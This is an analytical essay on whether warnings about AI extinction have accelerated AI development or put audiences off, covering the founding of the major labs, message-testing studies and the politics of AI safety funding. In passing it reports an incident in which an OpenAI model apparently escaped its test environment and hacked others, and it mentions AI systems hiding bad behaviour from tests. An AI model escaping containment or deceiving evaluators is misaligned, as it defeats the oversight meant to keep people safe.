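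Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. That August, Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference in California. According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people, Yudkowsky hosted the conference and the investor Peter Thiel paid for it. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture was an excuse to get a minute with Thiel. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, describes a party at Thiel's house where Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, won him over by talking about bishops and knights. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised.

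There is therefore good evidence that people worried about AI helped DeepMind meet its investor, Thiel, but less reason to think their warnings persuaded him. At the 2009 summit, he had said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising. The singularity is the point at which self-improving AI far surpasses humans. He already wanted the technology, and the summit gave him a chance to meet someone who was building it. The audience also heard a good deal about AI's promise, in talks with titles such as "AI against Aging".

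Other safety-minded investors played a smaller role than some accounts suggest. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* lists a seed investment by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds safety research. But Tallinn has said that his fund joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Fear played a clearer part in the founding of OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. Since AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI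 blog)* includes the email. In November, in an email OpenAI has since published, Altman promised bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Two months later, he drafted an answer to a journalist saying that it was wise to approach AI with caution and make sure no single company or person controlled it, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

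These emails are better evidence of motive than anything the founders said later, because the founders wrote them in private, before they had a successful company to defend. But Altman was asking Musk for help, and Musk was rich and known to fear AI, so Altman had a reason to echo his fears. The later accounts conflict. Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*). OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company and left when he couldn't control it (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's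 shift away from its original structure, so the verdict is weak evidence of how sincere the founders' fears were in 2015.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of extinction by AI to readers beyond specialist blogs, and according to Transformer, it partly motivated OpenAI's founding.

Unlike the friend Karnofsky imagines, Musk had accepted both claims. He told the jury that AI could make everyone prosperous, "but it could also kill us all". He and Altman set out to build AI because they also believed that nobody could prevent it and that the wrong people were ahead.

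### Anthropic and xAI

The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts that several safety researchers then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which they presented as a more safety-conscious alternative. Their safety pitch persuaded rationalists (a community around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking) and effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good) to provide most of the $580 million the company raised. People who feared AI therefore funded much of Anthropic's early work. The evidence about the founders' motives is weaker than for OpenAI, because it consists largely of what they said in public while raising money.

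Musk started another AI company, xAI, in 2023. Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and were racing each other to build a superintelligence that shares human interests for that reason. When Musk's lawyers wanted to question an expert about extinction at the 2026 trial, the judge called it ironic that their client was creating a company in "the exact space". Musk has since conceded that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk competes with both companies and may enjoy blaming them, but the remark also reflects badly on him.

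The METR researcher Daniel Filan compared the situation to an oil industry whose three biggest companies had all been founded by people very worried about climate change. He said anyone looking at it might think something was going wrong.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduced the tweet, Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when few took AGI seriously, and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) notes that this could be read as trolling, since Yudkowsky has said he cried alone at night after OpenAI was created.

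The tweet's claim about DeepMind is well supported, because Hassabis did meet Thiel through Yudkowsky's conference. But Hassabis had been pursuing Thiel for a year and might have reached him some other way. The evidence for the claim about OpenAI is largely Altman's word. He was there when it was founded, but in his 2015 emails to Musk he wrote about Google and didn't mention Yudkowsky, whose influence may have come partly through Bostrom's book. Nobody can test whether Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up AGI, and the engineers who built the systems are more plausible candidates. The tweet is fair evidence that warnings inspired some builders, but it doesn't show how much sooner AGI will arrive because of those warnings.

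### Messages that may feed a race

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky names two kinds of message that he would rather people did not spread in isolation, but he does not conclude that they should keep quiet. The first is that powerful AI matters enormously and may come soon. The second is that AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how, or with only the easily understood dangers explained. Calling something dangerous also implies that it is powerful. People who have learned only about the simple dangers may relax too early, when those problems seem to be under control.

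He wanted people to hear instead that an AI with harmful goals of its own could turn on whoever built it, so building one first would not be an advantage. He also wanted them to understand that an AI system might learn to hide bad behaviour, so tests that find nothing wrong could be misleading. He had other messages too, including that companies should have to show a system is safe before they release it, and that they may need to put humanity's interests ahead of their shareholders'.

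Karnofsky wanted listeners to understand all this well enough to defend it in a detailed argument, so he favoured repeated conversations over viral posts. He also took precautions with his own essays on AI. He called the series *The Most Important Century* because he expected talk of a century to excite the people he wanted to reach more than the people he worried about. He brought up dangerous AI goals before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them. He said he wasn't sure he had got the balance right, and he described no test of whether the precautions worked.

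His advice suits a listener who hears about AI's power and misses the danger. It would probably not have stopped OpenAI's founders, who already knew that AI might kill its makers. To hold back, they would have needed to believe that governments or companies could agree to stop. PauseAI addresses that belief directly by demanding a treaty, although Karnofsky feared that slogans such as "AI development should be illegal!" could do more harm than good.

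### Governments

Karnofsky worried most about people in and around governments, especially those in national security. He thinks officials are preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and pay less attention to dangers that threaten every country. An official who hears that AI will decide national power has a reason to fund it and to resist rules that slow it down. Learning that AI is also dangerous may make her more determined to build it, because she will not want a rival to have it first. If officials in the rival country reason the same way, each government's programme gives the other more reason to fear that its rival will get there first.

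An Astral Codex Ten post shows how hard this reasoning is to escape, even for someone who wants AI to slow down. The post asks whether the reader would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. It acknowledges that the dates are invented, but the question makes every delay seem to help a worse developer. A Chinese official could ask the same question with the names reversed. The author thought an agreement with China sounded really hard to reach. When AI policy experts asked whether it was harder than making superintelligence safe, he conceded that it wasn't.

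Karnofsky cites *Killer Apps* and *Technology Roulette*, which try to persuade policymakers that superiority is not the same as security. In 2026 Hassabis described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, on top of rivalry between states, and called for regulation that can keep pace (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). His description supports the claim that a race exists, but it doesn't show that campaigners started it. Officials also hear about AI's power from companies, the armed forces and the news, so a campaigner's briefing may add little.

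### Careers in safety and capabilities

Outreach also recruits students and engineers, some of whom may end up building the systems they came to make safe. OpenAI's early emails show how a mission helped it hire people who would turn down more money elsewhere. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. When DeepMind prepared large counter-offers, Altman reported that his recruits felt they had "do the right thing" on their side. OpenAI paid each member of its founding team $275,000 a year plus stock, while Greg Brockman, another founder, noted that Facebook's laboratory had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million. OpenAI promised to benefit humanity in general, so these recruits weren't all responding to talk of extinction.

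Others may move into capabilities work more gradually. Suppose a student takes a course on AI risk and learns machine learning to do safety research. She joins a company's safety team because the company has the newest models, and two years later she moves to a better-paid team that makes them more capable. Her friends may not object. An Astral Codex Ten post complained that people in AI safety got excited about a friend's new capabilities project when they might have shown some disapproval. The post also noted that two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest capabilities companies. The most prominent example of such a move is Anthropic's founders, who went from safety research at OpenAI to running a company that builds advanced models.

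Estimates of this drift are guesses unless they compare similar people who did and did not take a safety course. A study could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, and look at what both groups were working on five years later. Counting how many graduates work at AI companies would not measure the drift, because some of them do safety work there, and some safety work also makes products more useful. Many of the students could already program and liked AI, so they might have joined the same companies without the course.

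### Whether it would have happened anyway

Defenders of outreach can reply that these companies, or others like them, would have been founded anyway. Hassabis was already planning in 1997 to build a program that could beat the best human Go player, and early in his career Page said that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. On this view, the warnings had more effect on who led the race than on whether it happened, and it is better to have leaders who worry. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic paid for good safety teams and gave them the latest models, while Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, called warnings of catastrophe irresponsible. Karnofsky accepted that the world might have more time before dangerous AI arrived if nobody had tried to raise awareness, but he thought it would be worse off because almost nobody would be working on the danger.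 He isn't a neutral judge, since he now works at Anthropic. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* also asked whether he regretted the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI.

Critics can reply that a few years matter a great deal if safety research needs the time. Without the summit and its audience, DeepMind might have started later or stayed small, because early money for AGI was scarce. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, Thiel invested in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would, and a shortage of funds later pushed the company to sell itself to Google. Each company also gave people a reason to start the next. DeepMind's progress frightened OpenAI's founders, and OpenAI's safety researchers left to found Anthropic. Even Astral Codex Ten, which preferred these companies to their rivals,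 said OpenAI's creation had probably started a race.

People also dispute whether safety-minded founders improved the industry's conduct. An anonymous source quoted by Hodson said that before Google bought DeepMind, the two signed an agreement that put any future AGI under the control of an ethics board. Astral Codex Ten later described Google as stripping DeepMind of its autonomy. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that meant to share its technology openly, but it created a for-profit subsidiary and has largely given up open source. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes, Altman defended a policy partly because it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". That reason could reflect fear of a crowded race or a wish to protect OpenAI's market.

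Better records could narrow the disagreement. If other laboratories were only months behind DeepMind and OpenAI at each major advance, and were not simply copying them, the two companies can't have brought AGI forward by much. A gap of several years would support the critics. Researchers could judge the founders' influence by comparing their companies with equally capable rivals whose founders had no such fears, looking at how long each company tests a model before release and how often it delays a release even when the delay hurts the company. If the rivals are just as careful because customers or the law require it, the founders' concern has added little safety to offset the extra competition.

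## Whether talk of extinction puts audiences off

Campaigners worry that ordinary listeners who hear that AI could end humanity will laugh, feel helpless or stop listening, and will then be harder to persuade the next time someone raises the subject. They worry less often that a listener will go on to found an AI company, which few will do.

A study can seem to show that talk of extinction puts people off when it shows only that another message works better. Suppose 40% of people who hear no message support a law on AI safety, and 50% of those who hear that AI threatens jobs support it. If 45% support the law after hearing that AI could cause extinction, the extinction message works, but less well than the jobs message. If 40% support it, the extinction message has no effect, and it backfires only if support falls below 40%. A study that compared only the two messages would find in all three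 cases that the jobs message did better. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a group that hears neither message, or at least need to ask people's views before and after they hear one.

### Corrections that strengthen a false belief

The fear that persuasion can backfire owes much to *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). Participants read mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and some versions included a correction. The paper used the term "backfire effect" for cases where the correction made a group believe the false claim more strongly. In 2005, for example, conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did.

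Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people who read something unwelcome think up arguments against it. If they argue hard enough, they may finish with more reasons for their old view than they had before. To test for this, the researchers used an equation of this form:

*Belief in the false claim = a + b × correction + c × ideology + d × (correction × ideology) + e × political knowledge*

"Correction" is 1 for people who read the correction and 0 for everyone else, so reading it changes a person's belief in the claim by b + d × ideology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative), b is −0.2 and d is 0.2. The correction then lowers a very liberal reader's belief by 0.8 points and a centrist's by 0.2, has no effect on a slightly conservative reader, and raises a very conservative reader's belief by 0.4. If the audience is evenly spread across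 the scale, the correction works on average but still backfires on some of the people it was meant for.

The backfire finding became famous, and journalists often took it to mean that corrections generally do harm. Nyhan (2021) tried to correct that impression in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*. He and Reifler had run five experiments with undergraduates at one Catholic university, and the effect appeared in only two. *Processing political misinformation* notes that when they tested the Iraq correction again in 2006, it worked on conservatives. Nyhan and Reifler's explanation was that the war had come to matter less to conservatives.

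Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. An early version of their paper tested corrections on 36 topics with 8,100 people and found backfire on one, the Iraqi weapons, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016). The later version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people. It reported that no correction triggered backfire, although people were already polarised on those issues. Nyhan now calls backfire "extremely rare in practice".

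Fear appeals have a similar history. One experiment found that frightening messages about disease, and lists of myths and facts, made people more hesitant about vaccines. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated and extended the study but reproduced neither result. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* discusses why studies might find backfire where there is none. Many measured beliefs with a single question, which gives noisy results, and participants may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. But the same article also found some evidence that a climate message weakened left-wing participants' intentions to protect the environment.

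This research is reassuring about facts that anyone can check, but a warning about extinction is a forecast, and it usually comes with a request to support some policy. People can accept a fact and still draw their own conclusion from it, for instance that someone else is to blame for the problem. Nyhan and Reifler cite an experiment in which Republicans who read that neighbourhood conditions contribute to diabetes were less willing than a control group to support public health measures. Extinction by AI has so far been less partisan than such subjects, so most listeners have less reason to argue back.

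### Pressure and weak effects

People can also resist a message because they resent being pushed, which psychologists call reactance. It differs from arguing back because the listener may agree with the message. A man who knows that smoking is killing him may light a cigarette because his sister has told him not to. Reactance was one possible explanation for the soft-drink trial in which mothers drank more. If reactance works this way, an AI campaign that tells people to give up their chatbots is more likely to provoke it than one that describes a danger and lets them decide what to do.

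Messages leave people's views unchanged much more often than they push people away. To end up further from the speaker's view, a listener has to pay attention, care enough to argue or resent the pressure, and still feel that way later. Most people who see a poster about AI don't do all of this. Those who take in a message usually move a little towards it, and then the effect fades. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Nyhan attributes such reversals partly to politicians and media who keep repeating the false claim. Even people who accept a correction often go on using the false information when they reason, according to *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*.

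If AI follows the same pattern, a campaigner whose talk changes no one's mind has probably wasted her time but done no harm. She may also overestimate the effect of a talk that goes well if she measures opinion only right afterwards.

### The messages people prefer

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the AI study that campaigners cite most against talk of extinction, ranks messages by how compelling people find them. It surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, and weighted the answers by age, education, past vote and other characteristics. It tested 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most and least compelling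 equally often.

Jobs and children scored highest and existential risk lowest. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

None of this shows that the messages made any group less willing to act. The survey didn't measure people's willingness before and after they read the messages, and it had no control group that read none. One theme has to rank last even if all six make people more willing to act. The paper's suggestion that a popular movement built around catastrophe could be "even counterproductive" may be right, but its message test can't support that claim.

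Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message about mental health, in which a chatbot was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, which was zero without it. Someone might write a better message about extinction too, though the paper found that a message's theme generally mattered more than how it was written.

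People may also call a message compelling without changing their minds. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which people estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, read an argument, and then estimated it again. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers rated it the third most compelling, but only two arguments did worse at raising their estimates. The focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* hint at a similar gap. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

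Other researchers have watched reactions while a message unfolds. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds, in July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It recommends taking the topics in this order:

1. Problems people already recognise, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
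2. A recent event that makes worse ones believable. The script used the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others.
3. Future catastrophes, beginning with people who use AI to do terrible harm or to control others, and ending with AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Specific measures, such as government testing, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

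The phrase "AI is making people dumber" did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, although they worried about children. "AI is dehumanizing" did much better. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

The catastrophic part of the script failed with conservatives in the first round. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing. In the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the Hugging Face story, and says this had a sizeable persuasive effect. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. But the second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it dropped the line about people getting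 dumber, so the story may not explain the whole effect. Engagious gives no dial scores or numbers of participants. It also expected from the start that present problems should come first, and it reports no script that opened with extinction. The tests therefore show that starting with present problems can work, but not that it works better than another order.

### Making a distant danger feel close

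*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations for extinction's low score. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid progress in AI seems unrealistic. And they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI risk.

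A randomised study, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026), tested a remedy for the third problem, though on other subjects. Some participants wrote a story about their own lives after a policy had failed, with an AI system suggesting how to continue. In the stories for one experiment, with 1,007 people, the writer couldn't see a medical specialist for 14 months because the government had cut training grants. In those for the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted daily life. The researchers randomly assigned people to write such a story, read an expert's story on the same broad subject, or use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

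Writing the story made both dangers feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The effect on policy views was much larger for satellites. Support there rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. For science funding, it rose by 0.16 and 0.10, and the latter increase wasn't statistically significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising, but they had also changed the questions, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable.

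It is reasonable to conclude that vivid stories help, but people who feel a danger may not back a law against it. Extinction is also harder to use with this method than a months-long wait for a doctor, because people would struggle to write about their own lives after everyone has died. A story set in the years before the disaster might work better.

### What people think after hearing the warning

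*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest to testing whether extinction stories backfire, though its main question was different. It reports three experiments run in 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. The 10,800 participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read no headlines. Because one group read no headlines, the experiments could have detected a negative effect.

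In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read a few headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than people who read nothing. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A ten-point version of the question gave a weaker result. These shifts are small, and some readers may have moved the other way despite the average. Participants were also asked about signing a petition and, in the second experiment, about AI policy, but the article's main results cover only how people judged the risks. They don't rule out that some readers became more worried but less willing to do anything about it.

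In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a March event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unhindered rose from 50% to 70%.

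The survey's answer format partly explains that jump. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each as its midpoint, so a median in the 40–60% range could only stay at 50% or jump to another midpoint. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down.

Most of the people the warning might have put off were probably not in the room. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title says everyone will die, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll in 2023. About 180 people attended, and 40 answered only the first survey. If some of those 40 left in irritation, the figures don't include them. A speaker can therefore learn something from the result about the next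 bookshop audience, but very little about people who would never go.

The event probably caused the change, since news from outside is unlikely to have changed many minds within about an hour. But the study also had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the argument and how much from social pressure or from answering the same questions twice. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure but don't remove it. Soares was also the speaker and co-wrote the study. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine going up and none down. Among ten self-described experts, none went up and two went down, numbers too small to mean much.

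Shorter texts also seem to raise concern, but the evidence is poor. In a pilot study, Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, asked 100 people to read one of four short pieces on AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophe, 19% reported no change, and 2% were less concerned. He called it a definitive finding that a short text can influence concern. But the study had no control group, 20 of the 100 participants were his friends and family, and people judged their own change of mind on a scale with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less".

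Wilson's average scores were highest for a story about people gradually losing control of AI, but the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance. He also reported a "medium" effect size for concern and interpreted it as the effect of reading the texts. That statistic measures how much concern differed between the four texts, so it wouldn't show whether reading any of them affected concern more than reading nothing.

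A poll by AI Impacts comes closest to measuring a backfire. In the first round, readers saw counterarguments listed below each argument for AI risk. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the danger, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. The pollsters then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. In the main round, with about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Much of that movement may be noise, because people who answered with a slider had trouble selecting the same number twice.

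The first round may show that the counterarguments were good, rather than that the warning repelled anyone. A sceptic would say those 21 people had learned something. Still, a campaign that gets noticed will attract replies, and some people who read them would otherwise never have thought about the subject. Kestin raised objections at Harvard too, but Soares was there to answer them and estimates still rose. One reader of the AI Impacts poll proposed testing the effect of such answers by printing a response below each counterargument.

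The argument that did worst in that poll was that experts put a substantial probability, such as 5%, on human extinction. The average participant had started at 24%, so the same reader suspected that people had lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure. If so, an accurate and alarming statistic can make an audience less alarmed when its members had guessed something worse.

### Concern about present harms

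Lennard was not the first to complain that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this claim.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated AI as slightly *more* capable of causing immediate harms. The best evidence for the critics comes from the second experiment, where readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and when researchers test that many, a few will look true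 by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. The third, larger experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction that could also be chance.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that it "simply is not true" that discussing long-term AI risks distracts from present ones. Hoes made a weaker claim to the University of Zurich, that such discussion doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also applies the result only to individuals.

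The wider charge also has weaknesses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes a version in which extinction talk brings hype and investment, which then draw attention from real harms. It argues that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, that more investment need not make anyone ignore present harms, and that companies have reason to worry about harms that damage their brands. But it grants that executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could certainly distract from those harms. To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow committee hearings or research grants over several years.

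### Popularity and candour

If a campaigner who fears extinction above all reads the rankings and leads with children and jobs instead, she may well collect more signatures. Campaigners disagree about whether this misleads the people who sign.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* defends her approach on practical grounds. It recommends that campaigners deliberately link each near-term harm to broader rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. For example, a law passed after chatbots contributed to suicides could set up tests and audits that later help prevent a catastrophe. The plan is public, but a parent who sees an advert about chatbots is unlikely to look it up.

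In her defence, every campaigner chooses what to emphasise. A doctor who fears lung cancer may warn a teenage smoker about bad breath instead, and few people would call that a lie. The harms to children are real, and if the petition leads to a law that protects them, the parent who signed it gets what she wanted.

Her critics can reply that true statements may still leave a false impression. The parent may suppose that the group will be satisfied once chatbots are safe for children, although its founders want to stop the most advanced AI from being built at all. Habryka made a similar complaint about ControlAI's deepfake campaign, and Alfour rejected that complaint. Vague wording causes the same problem. A poll would count a voter and a campaigner as agreeing that "we could lose control of AI" even if the voter was thinking of companies that answer to nobody and the campaigner meant machines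 that nobody can switch off.

Leaving out extinction can also hurt the campaign. Like Leicht, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* warns that a movement about near harms may settle for superficial measures, such as parental controls. Supporters who have heard only about harm to children would have little reason to keep going after that. Engagious found in its first round that people backed all six policies in its script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A group that wants only those policies may therefore not need to talk about extinction, but one that wants to ban superintelligence can't count on the same people, because it is asking for much more and hasn't told them why.

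The order that Engagious recommends is a possible compromise, because anyone who hears the whole script learns that the speaker thinks AI itself may threaten humanity. But someone who sees a 30-second advert may hear only about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi's results give campaigners some reason to mention both extinction and present harms, since extinction headlines did not reliably make people care less about present harms. None of these studies measured how being open about a fear of extinction affects support for a campaign. A campaign could test this by offering everyone the same petition about children and chatbots, and telling a randomly chosen half that its organisers' greatest fear is extinction. If fewer people in that half signed, the difference would show how many signatures depended on people not knowing about that fear.

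## Whether campaigning splits the public by party or looks bought

A campaign can persuade most of the public and still fail if nearly everyone it persuades belongs to one party. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, and the president can veto them, so a cause that one party rejects seldom becomes law. Politicians may also stop listening if someone shows that donors paid for the outcry. Leicht, who opposes building a mass movement, expected that organised support for AI safety would look bought and that other causes would take it over. The US midterm elections of November 2026 offer evidence on these dangers, but most of it can be explained in more than one way.

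### How an issue becomes partisan

Few people have a settled opinion on how governments should test AI models, but most know which politicians they trust. When those politicians take a side, their supporters tend to follow. Political scientists call the politician's stance a cue, and cues can also repel people. Suppose a Republican voter thinks AI companies should have to report accidents. Then a Democratic candidate puts the idea in his adverts, and her own senator calls it an attack on American industry. Supporting the same proposal now means siding with people she has always voted against.

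Voters can't pick up a party line while the leaders of both parties agree or keep quiet, so polarisation often starts among politicians and reaches the public later. A campaign can accidentally polarise the public if it wins over one party's leaders first and they use the issue against their opponents.

Concern about AI risk can grow in both parties even as the gap between them widens. In a hypothetical example, support for compulsory safety tests rises from 50% to 75% among Democrats and from 45% to 52% among Republicans in the year after a campaign starts. The gap grows from 5 points to 23, but more Republicans want the tests than before. The campaign backfired among Republicans only if more than 52% of them would have wanted the tests without it.

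### How funding makes real support look manufactured

Funding does a different kind of damage. Leicht argued that it makes supporters a less useful sign of what other voters feel. People recruited by a foundation may be sincere, but a politician who learns about the money may discount both them and the people who complained unprompted.

Letters and rallies are easier to manufacture than a secret ballot or a good poll, in which the pollster chooses whom to ask. Even if donors paid for the adverts that changed voters' minds, those voters' ballots still count, so a politician who dismisses them as astroturf may lose her seat.

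### From the moratorium vote to the super PACs

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Four months later, Weigel still found worries about AI "without an anchor in one party" (*Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, 2025). In a new poll, only 17% of Americans wanted AI used more in everyday life. President Trump was trying to stop state regulation, but some of his prominent supporters wanted limits. Democrats had just won local elections wherever they campaigned on limiting AI. Weigel wrote that the subject suited them because they were used to attacking billionaires, and going after chatbots that harm children felt like going after tobacco companies in the 1990s.

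David Sacks, who advised Trump on technology, has complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase that presents fear of AI as the product of an organised lobby. There is a well-funded lobby. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups have had ample money for years, including from Coefficient Giving, which has close ties to executives at Anthropic. In April 2026 journalists reported on influencers who had received funding to post about AI. A viewer who took one of their videos for the influencer's own opinion and then learned about the funding would have reason to doubt the next one.

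The super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections, brought in much more money. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation in place of state laws, started in August 2025. Its largest backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First started months later to oppose it and wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to a nonprofit linked to Public First, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs.

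The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that by June, Public First's side had also received millions from donors whose names were not public. It describes adverts so generic that viewers could hardly have guessed they had anything to do with AI. One quoted Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported. Another praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, for standing up to drug companies. The committees had names such as "Jobs and Democracy" and "American Mission". Both sides hid what they wanted from the people they were trying to persuade, though this isn't quite astroturfing, because neither was inventing supporters. Votes for Maloy after such an advert are also no evidence of what those voters think about AI.

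### Alex Bores and the industry's money

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. He had written New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety procedures and disclose breaches. In November 2025 he was one of many Democrats seeking an open seat in Manhattan, and was well behind the leaders. Weigel reported that the attack helped his campaign because Bores could tell voters that the industry was terrified of him.

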